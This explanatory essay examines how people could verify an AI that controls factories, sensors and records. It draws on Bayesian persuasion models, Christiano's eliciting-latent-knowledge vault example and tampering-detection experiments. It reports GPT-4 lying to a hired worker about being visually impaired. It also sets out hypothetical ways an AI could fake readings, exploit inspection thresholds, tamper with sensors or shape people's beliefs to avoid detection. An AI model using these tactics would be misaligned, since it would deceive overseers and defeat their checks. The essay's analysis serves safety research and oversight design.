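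Schneider's case relies partly on speculation about alien civilizations and quantum computers, but also on how AIs have already behaved. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, the model hired a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told him it was a human with impaired vision. An AI could hide a violation in a chemical plant without simulating a universe, as long as it controlled the samplers and had something to gain.

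A motive makes deception more likely, but it also makes the lies easier to predict. The demon might lie about anything, whereas an AI that is hiding nerve agent has reason to lie about chemical reactors and raw materials, but probably not about the age of the pyramids. People can therefore focus whatever independent checks they have on the few facts that a violator would need to falsify. They may also be able to weaken the motive by reducing what the AI would gain from a violation. Neither approach works well if they have misunderstood the AI's motive, which is more likely if they learned about it from the AI.

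### The limits of a real deceiver

Physics limits what a deceiver can hide. A factory needs raw materials and energy, and it gives off heat and waste. An AI cannot change that, however capable it is. It can only stop people from noticing, so someone with her own filter at the fence might still detect the waste. This doesn't help once every instrument within reach of the evidence reports through the AI. It also helps little if the AI has found a way to make the product that leaves no trace human chemists would recognize, or can tamper in ways that no sensor reveals.

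Deception also takes money and effort. Chalmers describes a simulation that saves both by creating only what its victim is looking at. When the victim walks into the next room, the simulators quickly build it to match what he remembers. This takes little work to start but more to keep up. A real deceiver can likewise prepare only the places where it expects inspectors. Inspectors can make this harder by choosing sites at random. Suppose a violator has prepared 90 of 100 suspicious sites. Three random visits have a 27% chance of reaching at least one unprepared site, and 20 visits have a 90% chance. To be safe, the violator would have to prepare all 100, which might cost more than the violation is worth, but it will do so if convincing fakes become cheap enough.

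Short notice also limits the deceiver, though it works better for physical evidence than for data. An AI could generate a year of consistent sampler readings faster than an inspector could type her request, but it would need much longer to clean out a reactor. Both random choice and short notice lose their value if the AI runs the lottery that picks the sites or books the inspector's flights. The AI could also delay her, as in *The Thirteenth Floor*, a film Chalmers mentions, in which only California has been simulated and a driver heading for Nevada finds the road closed for repair. One such delay proves little, but repeated delays give the inspector reason to be suspicious.

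Chalmers and Schwitzgebel disagree about how hard it is to keep a deception consistent when many people are watching. Schwitzgebel suggests that simulators could create a single city and fake the rest, including the news from abroad and the residents' memories of their travels. Chalmers replies that a New Yorker back from San Francisco has detailed memories, and that producing them would take a detailed model of San Francisco. If she has a long video call with a friend in California, the simulators need something close to a full simulation of him, and then of the people he talks about. The simulation soon grows to include billions of people. Schwitzgebel thinks the simulators could tolerate some mistakes and repair them by rewriting people's memories.

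Chalmers's argument is more reassuring about big lies than small ones. An AI that invented a city would have to deceive many people, but one that lied about what a single automated reactor did at night would perhaps have no witnesses to deceive. If truck drivers or neighbors did see something, the AI would have to make its records agree with their memories, which it cannot rewrite. This helps only if the witnesses can compare what they saw without going through the AI. If they can talk only over its network, it can alter their messages or invent extra witnesses. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has already built an imitation of the philosopher Daniel Dennett that some people could not tell from the original, though only in short samples of text.

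Unlike the demon, the AI also did not create the world it operates in. People had chemistry textbooks, thermometers and experience of running factories before it arrived. They are like Chalmers's man who was hooked up yesterday and is wrong about being in Las Vegas but right that he was born in Sydney. They can use this older knowledge to check some of what the AI tells them, for instance by comparing its account of a compound with a textbook printed before the AI existed. But they can't use a textbook to check what a reactor did last night. Older knowledge also becomes less useful as chemists retire, libraries replace their books with files the AI maintains, and factories adopt processes no human has ever understood.

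These limits help only if people can recognize when something doesn't fit. Descartes's demon could interfere even with his reasoning, making him go wrong whenever he added two and three. Chalmers treats mind control as a separate problem from simulation, and admits that this kind of skepticism is especially hard to defeat. An AI could have much the same effect without touching anyone's brain if people relied on it to think for them. Suppose an inspector notices that a plant is using too much electricity and asks the AI whether this matters. If she has no way to judge its answer, the AI can explain the discrepancy away.

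## How much does a party gain by choosing what evidence exists?

Suppose an AI designs the tests but never forges a reading or drops a message, and people see every result exactly as it came out. The AI may still have an advantage, because it can choose tests that leave it with nothing to explain away. Economists study this advantage as Bayesian persuasion, in which a "sender" designs the evidence and a "receiver" acts on it.

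### A prosecutor who designs the investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both think the defendant is guilty with probability 30%, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law then requires him to report the full outcome. This requirement, which economists call commitment power, restricts the prosecutor but also allows the judge to believe him.

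Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. If there are 100 defendants, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she concludes that a defendant it points to has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent.

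Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's possible beliefs after seeing the evidence, weighted by their probabilities, average to her belief before seeing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayes plausibility. In the example, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. They prove that for any set of beliefs with the right average, some investigation produces it, so the prosecutor designs evidence by choosing how to split the prior.

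A graph of the sender's payoff against the judge's belief shows the best split. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the belief is below 50% and 1 otherwise. If he splits the prior between two beliefs, his average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining their points on the graph. The concave closure shows the highest payoff he can reach this way from each prior. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 at a prior of 0% to 1 at a prior of 50%, so its height at 30% is 0.6. A sender gains from designing the evidence whenever the closure lies above the original graph at the prior.

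### An agreement with a 90% threshold

In the nerve-agent case, suppose people are initially 60% confident that the AI complies and will let its factories run only if their confidence reaches at least 90%. That threshold is right if trusting a violator is nine times as bad as shutting down a compliant party. The AI wants approval whether or not it complies.

Imagine 300 such cases, 180 with an AI that complies and 120 with one that doesn't. With a perfect test, people approve only the 180, or 60%. The test that is best for the AI passes all 180 and also 20 of the 120 violators, or one in six. People know this, but 180 of the 200 AIs that pass do comply, so a pass makes people exactly 90% confident of compliance and they approve. The AI is therefore approved in 66.7% of cases. It could achieve this with samplers that detect five of six equally likely ways of making the agent, and every reading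 would be true.

A pass on this test has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it raises the odds of compliance from 1.5 to 9. Here the AI chooses the probability that a violator produces a clean reading, and it sets that probability as high as people will tolerate.

The seemingly modest gain from 60% to 66.7% causes people a larger loss. If shutting down an honest party counts as a loss of 1 and trusting a violator as a loss of 9, then with no test people shut down 180 honest parties and lose 180. With the AI's test they trust 20 violators and also lose 180, so they are no better off than if they had never seen a report. A perfect test would have cut the loss to zero.

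People can change this if they can commit in advance to a stricter threshold. If they approved only at 95% confidence, the AI could pass only about 9 of the 120 violators, and the loss would fall to about 85. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver could force full disclosure by committing to the sender's worst outcome unless she was certain. Real tests never give certainty, however. And once a report has made people 92% confident, approving is better for them than refusing, so an AI that expects them to give in will ignore their threat to refuse.

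People could also replace the all-or-nothing decision with a graded one, letting the factories run at a share of capacity equal to the square of their own confidence. A perfect test then gives the AI 60% of capacity on average, while the one-in-six test gives it only 54% (two-thirds of 0.9²). The AI's payoff now curves upward as confidence rises, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is always best for a sender with such a payoff. This too works only if people stick to the rule.

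### Adding a test of the verifier's own

Now suppose people have their own test, which detects a violation with probability d and never gives a false alarm. The AI knows d when it designs its test. Let s be the share of violators that the AI's test passes.

A violator wins approval only if it passes the AI's test and escapes the other one, which happens with probability s × (1 − d). A complying party always comes out clean on both. Two clean results therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 / (s × (1 − d)). People need a ratio of 6, so they approve as long as s × (1 − d) is at most 1/6. The AI chooses the largest s that they will accept:

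s = 1 / (6 × (1 − d))

With d at 50%, the AI passes one violator in three instead of one in six. People catch half of these, so one violator in six still gets through and the AI still wins 66.7% of the time. It can keep compensating for a higher d by passing more violators until d = 5/6, where s reaches 1 and it passes everyone. A better test reduces its success only beyond that point.

| Violations the verifier's test detects (d) | Violators the AI's test passes (s) | Approvals | Confidence after two clean results | Loss in 300 cases |
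|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 66.7% | 90% | 180 |
| 50% | 33% | 66.7% | 90% | 180 |
| 75% | 67% | 66.7% | 90% | 180 |
| 83.3% | 100% | 66.7% | 90% | 180 |
| 90% | 100% | 64% | 94% | 108 |
| 95% | 100% | 62% | 97% | 54 |

The turning point is where people could approve based on their own test alone. Below it, they can't reach 90% without the AI's report, and the AI gives them just enough information to get there.

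*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) finds the same pattern for a test that flags false statements, and its formula also puts the threshold at 5/6 for these numbers. A sender in the model can defeat the lie detector completely if the rules allow vague statements, since "the factory complies or it doesn't" is never false. A test of the factory itself lacks that weakness. Min and Ederer also find that a low rate of false alarms hurts the sender without helping the receiver. In the compliance example, a 2% rate would cut approvals to 65.3% and leave people's loss at 180.

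Min and Ederer also consider a much more useful test, which sometimes reveals the truth whether or not there was a violation. Suppose a thorough inspection settles the question half the time and otherwise finds nothing. The AI cannot compensate by passing more violators, because an inspection without a verdict does not raise anyone's confidence. It still passes one in six, and people's loss halves to 90. A sampler that catches half of all violations would not have reduced their loss, because finding no violation is mildly reassuring and the AI can exploit that.

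### Penalties and secret tests

These results treat violation as given, but the AI chooses whether to violate, and the 60% should depend on what it stands to gain. They also assume, as Min and Ederer do, that a sender who is caught loses only the approval.

Suppose instead that the AI receives a penalty, c, whenever people's test finds a violation that its own test had passed, with c measured in units of one approval. Passing one more violator then brings an approval with probability 1 − d and the penalty with probability d, so the AI gains only if 1 − d is greater than d × c. If people's test catches half of violations, any penalty worth more than one approval makes the AI pass no violators, so even a mediocre test can be useful if the penalty is large enough.

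This works only if the errors of people's test are independent of the AI's signal. If the AI knows which violations the test will miss, it can pass only those and never be penalized.

Keeping a test secret also helps people. Suppose the AI passes one violator in six because it believes that people have no test, but they have one that catches half of violators. They now approve 190 cases instead of 200, and their loss falls from 180 to 90. An AI that suspects a test could gamble by passing one violator in three. But if there were no test, people would be only 82% confident that a passed case complied, and they would approve nothing. With these numbers, the gamble benefits the AI only if it is more than 95% sure that the test exists. People who have a test therefore keep its full benefit unless the AI is nearly certain that it exists.

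The AI's best design is also fragile, because it leaves people's confidence exactly at the threshold for approval. If an unexpected further test proved compliance in 18 of the 200 approved cases and lowered confidence to 89% in the rest, approvals would fall from 200 to 18. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) studies a sender who does not know what else the receiver may learn. This sender first finds the designs that do best in the worst case, then chooses among them using its best guess about what the receiver will learn. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) shows that if this sender can never rule out that the receiver will learn the whole truth, it can do no better than full disclosure. An AI need not be that cautious, though, and it will know something about people's other sources if they run on its network.

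### When the sender may break its word

The prosecutor has to report what he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow give similar cases, such as drug trials, where the company must submit the design to the regulator before any data come in. But an AI that runs the laboratory may be able to announce one test and then report whatever suits it.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who is only sometimes bound by the study it announces. In the paper's example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and announces a central bank study of the economy, which is good or bad with equal probability. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it is at least 75% confident that the economy is good, none (0) if it is at least 75% confident that it is bad, and a small one (1) in between. With some probability, the bank carries out the study honestly. Otherwise, the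 head of state secretly decides what the bank reports, and the firm can't tell which happened.

If the bank is fully credible, the leader commissions a report that is right three times out of four. The firm invests 2 after good news and 1 after bad news, or 3/2 on average. Its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

If the bank is honest only two-thirds of the time, this report no longer works, because good news might come from the leader. She must commission a fully accurate study to restore trust in it. Good news then comes two-thirds of the time and leaves the firm exactly 75% confident. The firm invests 2 after good news and nothing after bad news, for an average of 4/3. Its expected profit rises to 1/3, so it gains from its distrust. If credibility drops any further, the firm will not invest 2 even if the study is fully accurate, and average investment falls abruptly to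 1.

The result is different in the compliance example. Suppose the AI's announced test runs honestly with some probability and otherwise reports a pass whatever the AI did. If the chance of interference is 1/6, violators pass at least one time in six however good the test is. The AI must then announce a perfect test, and it still wins approval 66.7% of the time. If the chance is any higher, a pass is never enough, and even an AI that complies is never approved. A compliant AI therefore has its own reason to make its reports hard to tamper with. People's loss is 180 throughout, so distrust gains them nothing. They could gain from it only if they had a useful middle option, like the firm's small investment.

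Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication gives a sender more than full commitment does. The AI can therefore achieve at most 66.7% against people who reason correctly from the right prior, whatever it discloses, conceals or lies about.

### Treating silence as bad news

Sometimes a sender cannot lie but can withhold evidence. Suppose the AI knows how many kilograms of a precursor chemical are missing and can prove any true statement about the amount. If people restrict its factories a little more for every kilogram they think is missing, an AI with nothing missing will prove it. People will then infer from silence that something is missing, so an AI with one kilogram missing will prove that it is only one. Economists call this process unraveling, and it continues until people infer from silence that the largest possible amount is missing.

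Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that such skepticism can be enough without any competing source if the decision maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and the sender's preferences. People checking the AI know the AI's preferences but may not know the relevant variables. For example, an AI that has found a way to make nerve agent without that precursor can truthfully account for every kilogram of it.

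Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that unraveling can also fail if people only approve or reject. Say the missing amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 kg, and people approve if they expect 20 kg or less. The AI can prove "under 40 kg" whenever that is true. People then expect 20 kg on average, so they approve 40% of the time instead of the 20% they would with exact figures. An AI with 5 kg missing has no reason to be more precise, since it gets approval anyway. Titova and Zhang show that with two possible actions and a fine enough range of facts, verifiable statements can give the sender as much as commitment would. People can avoid this by treating "under 40 kg" as 40 kg, but only if the AI expects them to.

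How much a missing record should count against a party depends on what evidence ought to exist. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, shows that a receiver who expects the sender to hold more evidence responds less favorably to whatever the sender discloses. Suppose only a complying AI can have a clean log, and a complying AI loses its log through an innocent fault 10% of the time. A missing log then lowers confidence that the AI complied from 60% to 13%. If innocent faults caused it to lose half its logs, confidence would fall only to 43%. A missing record is therefore more informative when an agreement specifies which records the AI must keep and makes innocent losses rare.

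People also need to know how many tests took place. If the AI can run its one-in-six test ten times in private and show only the best result, a violator passes 84% of the time, and confidence after a pass should be 64%, not 90%. If people know the number of attempts, they can allow for it, and the AI can use a stricter test. With two attempts, a test that passes a violator 8.7% of the time on each gives the same one in six overall. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes equilibria in which a sender repeats an experiment, discloses the best outcome and still does as well as if it had been bound to report everything.

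Uncertainty about the number of attempts can lower the sender's payoff. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that commits publicly to one experiment and may then run more in private. The sender gets less than its full-commitment payoff if the receiver is unsure enough how many more experiments it can run and if the sender would be tempted to disclose selectively after running its ideal experiment. An honest AI would therefore benefit from a public register of tests.

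A party that tests in private can also choose what not to learn. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024), a skeptical receiver learns everything the sender discovered, as long as the sender can prove at least some good news. The sender still gains by choosing what to remain ignorant of. Making its claims more verifiable then acts like giving it more power to commit, and the benefit can go to the sender. Escudé finds that the receiver does best when only conclusive good news is verifiable, because the sender then has to find out the whole truth to persuade the receiver.

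### Rival senders

Suppose a second AI wants the factories shut and can run its own tests on them. If the first AI leaves people at 90%, the rival can add the faint further test that cuts approvals from 200 to 18. The first AI is therefore better off running a perfect test and keeping 180 approvals.

Gentzkow and Kamenica generalized this reasoning to any number of senders. Collina and colleagues summarize the result in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) as showing that competition leads to full revelation in every equilibrium if the senders' payoffs are "globally nonlinear". *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) adds that the model lets senders correlate their signals in any way they like, which is a strong assumption for a rival that may have no access to the factories. Opposed interests also matter, because two AIs that both want approval have no reason to spoil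 the design that suits them both.

Collina and colleagues study competition among several AIs that advise one person and are each misaligned in a different way. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) drops the usual assumption that all senders see the same truth, and shows that a receiver can still get truthful reports and the best possible payoff by randomizing how she acts on those reports.

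In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that when disclosure is costly, each sender may reveal less because others are revealing more. A receiver can then be worse off with an additional sender, or with better information of her own.

### Imperfect reasoning and a shaped prior

The receiver in most of these models knows how the sender designed the test and applies Bayes' rule without error, so on average the evidence never leaves her worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason. In their simple model of lobbying, an industry funds either a fully revealing study or none. Real industry-funded studies tend to favor the industry, which suggests that their audience may not discount them properly, though Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention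 other explanations.

Mistakes of this kind can cause far greater losses than a clever design does. If people treat the AI's test as perfect, the AI passes everyone, people approve all 300 cases, and they lose 1,080, six times what they would lose by ignoring the AI. Reasoning correctly can also be hard. Collina and colleagues note that, with several senders, computing the receiver's best response can be intractable in the worst case.

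Most of the models also assume that both sides start with the same prior and that the sender cannot change it. An AI that writes the textbooks and answers people's questions might change it long before any test. Suppose it persuades people that 80% of such AIs comply, when only 60% do. It can then pass 44% of violators and win approval 78% of the time. People will believe that 10% of the AIs they approve are violators, but the true share will be 23%, and their loss will rise from 180 to 480. If the AI can raise their prior to 90%, they will approve without any test. Such an AI would also have reason to keep the evidence vague. Kartik and colleagues show that when two people start from different priors, each expects more informative evidence to move the other toward their own view, so an AI that knows people are too trusting will expect informative evidence to make them less trusting.

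## Can an AI be made to report what its overseers cannot see?

An AI that runs the factories presumably represents internally whether they make nerve agent. If people could train it to answer questions about this honestly, it would matter much less who controlled the samplers. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, call the problem of getting such honest answers eliciting latent knowledge. A latent fact is one the verifier cannot observe directly, such as what happened inside a sealed reactor last night.

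### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduced the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. The vault is full of machinery too complicated for people to operate, and they can see inside only through a camera. The AI chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan.
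2. A model trained on human judgments rates how good the predicted footage looks.
3. The AI searches through many plans and carries out one with a high rating.

Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a diamond. Both kinds produce footage that looks good, so the search may select either. Tampering can be an easy way to get a high rating, so no part of the system needs a motive to deceive anyone, unlike the deceivers in the skeptical arguments.

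The predictor still has to take the tampering into account, or it could not predict what a hacked camera will show. Christiano and his co-authors therefore propose adding a "reporter", a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

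They favor extra cameras too, but don't want to depend on them. A capable enough planner might fool every camera, and people would be permanently competing with a system that searches for ways around each new one. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano (2021) imagined how such a contest could end. AIs run the factories, the investment funds and the army, and people judge them by results. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a good quarter that brought in no revenue. People respond by auditing the auditors, adding hundreds of cameras and penalizing any fraud that comes to light later. Eventually AIs build the sensors as well, and people can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons except by asking another AI. The monitoring then breaks down "in a way that leaves no trace on any of our reports". Christiano did not mean the story as a forecast, and expected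 alignment to be easier, society to be less competent and the outcome to be better.

### Two reporters with the same score

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. Christiano and his co-authors consider letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. People would reward the reporter for right answers and hope it stayed honest when the plans became too complicated to follow.

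Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from seeing the plan and the predicted footage.

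| What happens | Footage | Direct translator: is it safe? | Human simulator: is it safe? | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

On 1,000 training questions that people answer correctly, both reporters score 1,000. If people get ten of the answers wrong in a predictable way, the simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the translator scores 990. Careful labeling can therefore, at best, make the translator's score equal to the simulator's.

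Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that works even in the worst case. In their procedure, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would fail. The human simulator is one such failure. It shows that the training could go wrong, but they left open which reporter the usual training algorithm would find.

This uncertainty limits how much a verifier can learn from the reporter's answers. Suppose people think the reporter is equally likely to be the translator or the simulator, and the AI can hide any violation from them. The translator would reveal every violation and the simulator none, so a violator has a 50% chance of getting a clean answer (p in the terms used earlier). A clean answer then raises belief in compliance from 60% to only 75%. More training questions don't help, because both reporters answer them all correctly.

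### Hidden sensors, imaginary sensors and experiments

People might give the labelers evidence that the AI does not have. They could install microphones or seismographs and never ask the AI to predict the readings. The labelers would check these readings before answering the training questions, and would sometimes notice tampering that the camera missed. A reporter that simulated someone watching only the camera would then score lower than an honest one.

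Unfortunately, training might just produce a better simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and then what a person would conclude from them. This may not take much more computation. The AI might notice the extra sensors, or guess where they are from what it knows about people's past behavior. If it isn't sure that a sensor exists, it can work out what the sensor would have shown and assume that the labeler saw it.

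Critics of this argument point out that overseers control the AI's training data, and say that overseers without that control have already lost. An AI whose training data all predate the new sensors could hardly have learned to fool them. One critic also suggested training a model to trust the extra sensor above everything else, but feeding it a recording of an uneventful day from that sensor whenever people use the model to choose plans. Fooling the real sensor would then give a plan no advantage.

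The reply is that a capable AI is hard to keep ignorant. It would have to know a great deal about human civilization but not that people can build microphones, and removing that knowledge might make it worse at its job. The critics' assumption is reasonable for the vault, where people can assemble the training data before the AI starts work. It is much less reasonable in the nerve-agent case, because the AI already runs the archive that the data would come from.

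People could also use predicted readings from sensors they never install. They would build randomly chosen sensors and train a model to predict each one's readings from its description. Labelers could then consult predictions for thousands of imaginary sensors. But every sensor in the training data existed. If the model has information showing that there is no microphone above the door, it may treat a description of one as a sign that something odd has happened, and its prediction could be almost anything. Even a sensible prediction may be useless, because if the AI would have found and disabled a real microphone there, the correct prediction is what a disabled microphone records.

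To get around this, people could alter the training data, for instance by substituting readings from an undamaged replacement whenever someone tampers with a sensor. The model might then learn to predict what an untouched sensor would show, but it might equally learn to predict the results of whatever process people used to make the examples, which would bring back the original problem.

A third approach is to investigate afterward. People could ask a second AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering. It might, for example, guide them through building an X-ray machine that shows the diamond is missing. But sometimes no experiment would work, because the tampering has disabled the equipment people would need. In an extreme case, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room with imitations that no sensor would reveal. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make the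 sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk.

The second AI could also use an experiment to do the tampering, for example by disconnecting the camera and then presenting the disconnected camera as its discovery. If it can stage such a discovery in any vault, the discovery is equally likely whether or not the vault had already been tampered with (a likelihood ratio of 1), so people learn nothing from it. They could allow only experiments simple enough for them to understand, but then human experimenters would be competing with a much more capable manipulator.

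Counting steps can fail to distinguish existing tampering from staged tampering, even if exposing tampering takes fewer steps than staging it. Suppose tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to expose. A quick job of 200 steps then takes 10 to expose, and a thorough one of 3,100 steps takes 300. Anyone could stage the quick job in an untouched vault in 200 steps, fewer than the 300 needed to expose the thorough job, so the thoroughly tampered vault looks no more suspicious than the untouched one.

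These counterexamples matter most to a verifier who wants a guarantee. One who only needs to lower p from 50% to 5% may be satisfied with a hidden microphone, even though a perfect adversary would have found it.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) puts the argument about the two reporters into mathematical form. It represents the world as a causal influence diagram, a network in which arrows show how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. A fact is observable for a party if an arrow runs directly from it to that party's decision. Otherwise it is latent for that party, even if others can observe it. For example, astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet was latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

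In the nerve-agent case, people see the sampler's reading but not the production itself, so their feedback to the AI can depend on the reading but not directly on the production.

Let Y be the fact in question and O everything the AI observes. Friedl and her or his colleagues' definitions then come to this:

- The answer y is truthful if Y = y.
- The answer y is honest if the AI's own model of the world makes y at least as probable as any alternative y′, that is, Pr(Y = y | O) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | O).

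A soccer referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their mistakes, is honest but not truthful, because he says what he believes but his belief is false. If an AI is sufficiently capable and observes enough to settle the question, its best guess is always right, so its honest answers are also true. Rewarding such an AI for true answers therefore also rewards honest ones, as long as whoever gives the reward can recognize the truth.

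The counterpart of the human simulator in this framework is the evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. The evaluator may be a person or an automated check. Two theorems describe when training can produce such an AI:

- **Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means that the AI earns the highest expected reward however circumstances change. "Learnable" excludes random slips, which an AI could not anticipate.
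- **Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable AIs, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

An example of the first is an inspector who always mistakes a certain by-product of nerve agent for pesticide residue. The AI gets the most reward by agreeing with her. For the second, Friedl and colleagues imagine an engineer who correctly labels thousands of programs as working or faulty. An AI trained on the labels may have learned either to recognize faults or to predict what the engineer will say. Nobody can tell which until it evaluates a program whose fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

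Theorem 5.2 assumes that training is indifferent, meaning that it might return any AI that earns full reward on the training examples. Real training algorithms are probably not indifferent. They may favor simple or fast programs, for example. If honesty were the simpler policy, training might reliably produce it and the theorem would not apply, but if simulating the evaluator were simpler, the outlook would be worse than the theorem implies. The paper's title therefore overstates its result, which is that correct feedback on an AI's answers cannot by itself guarantee honesty.

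Some of the assumptions also make the problem easier than it would be in practice. One is that the AI and its overseers divide the world into the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. Christiano and his co-authors consider matching an AI's concepts to human ones a crucial part of the difficulty. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward, which may be false if the answer determines whether a factory stays open.

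### Looking inside the model

The theorems leave open whether people could do better with feedback based on the AI's internal workings. If they could read its beliefs, they could reward it for answers that matched those beliefs. Friedl and colleagues leave this to future work, but researchers had already proposed many ways to use a predictor's internal state.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors worked, offered prizes for such ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Each prize-winning proposal overcame the counterexamples listed so far, and the center then described new ones.

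A hacked camera can show the same footage whether or not the diamond is there. The simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the translator's answer changes. One group of proposals would therefore reward reporters whose answers respond to the predictor's internal state. But a simulator could make its answers vary, without being any more honest, by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the footage.

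Another proposal was to penalize sudden jumps in the AI's answers during training. In one example, a thief repeatedly slides a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen moves into place between two frames, so nobody watching can see it happen. The simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the thief has done almost the same thing as before. However, small changes in the predictor's internal state need not correspond to small changes in the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" can reverse the situation described, and an honest translator's answers would jump too.

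These are again possible failures, with no estimate of how often they would occur. Experiments can give some idea of how well such methods work on actual models.

### What happened in experiments

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) models a vault as a Python list containing an object called "Diamond". A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". The robber can replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the description.

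The training data contained 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted examples, all three measurements indicated that the diamond was present when it was gone, and the methods had to find these examples without labels. Three more datasets covered other kinds of tampering or misleading evidence. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a profit but may deceive an auditor instead. The auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyzes the transactions. Another dataset contained programs that passed their tests but were wrong.

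One of the more successful methods looked for traces of tampering in the model's internal activations. It learned from examples in which the measurements disagreed, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and then searched for similar traces in examples where they all agreed. It did better than simple baselines on the vault, the stories and a third dataset of modified texts, though it was still far from perfect on the stories. On the programs, no method did nearly as well as a classifier trained on the true answers.

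This is early evidence from small models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers created the tampering themselves, so no AI was trying to avoid detection. The method needs botched attempts to learn from, and a more capable AI might leave very few.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for getting true answers to questions that people cannot check. Some of these methods use no human answers and instead look, for example, for a pattern in a model's activations that takes opposite values when the model sees a claim marked true and the same claim marked false. Others train on easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The tests used Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

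In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The methods seem to pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the model, and somebody's opinion is more prominent than punctuation. That is a bad sign for using them to avoid a human simulator, because a simulator tracks somebody's opinion.

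Political statements caused a similar problem. When the researchers asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

A test with computer commands comes closer to the position of a verifier, who usually has many innocent examples and few known violations. Each method's score was the probability that it would rank a random malicious command sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method exceeded 0.75. It had been trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and used none of the command examples. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. A verifier with no known violations to test it on could not have known which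 score to expect.

The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, and the methods were about as confident on the politics as on the math. A summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining several methods helped in some cases, but not reliably.

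These scores may not carry over to today's best models, which are far more capable than Llama 3.1. The study also excludes AIs that deliberately interfere with the methods, the case that would worry a verifier most.

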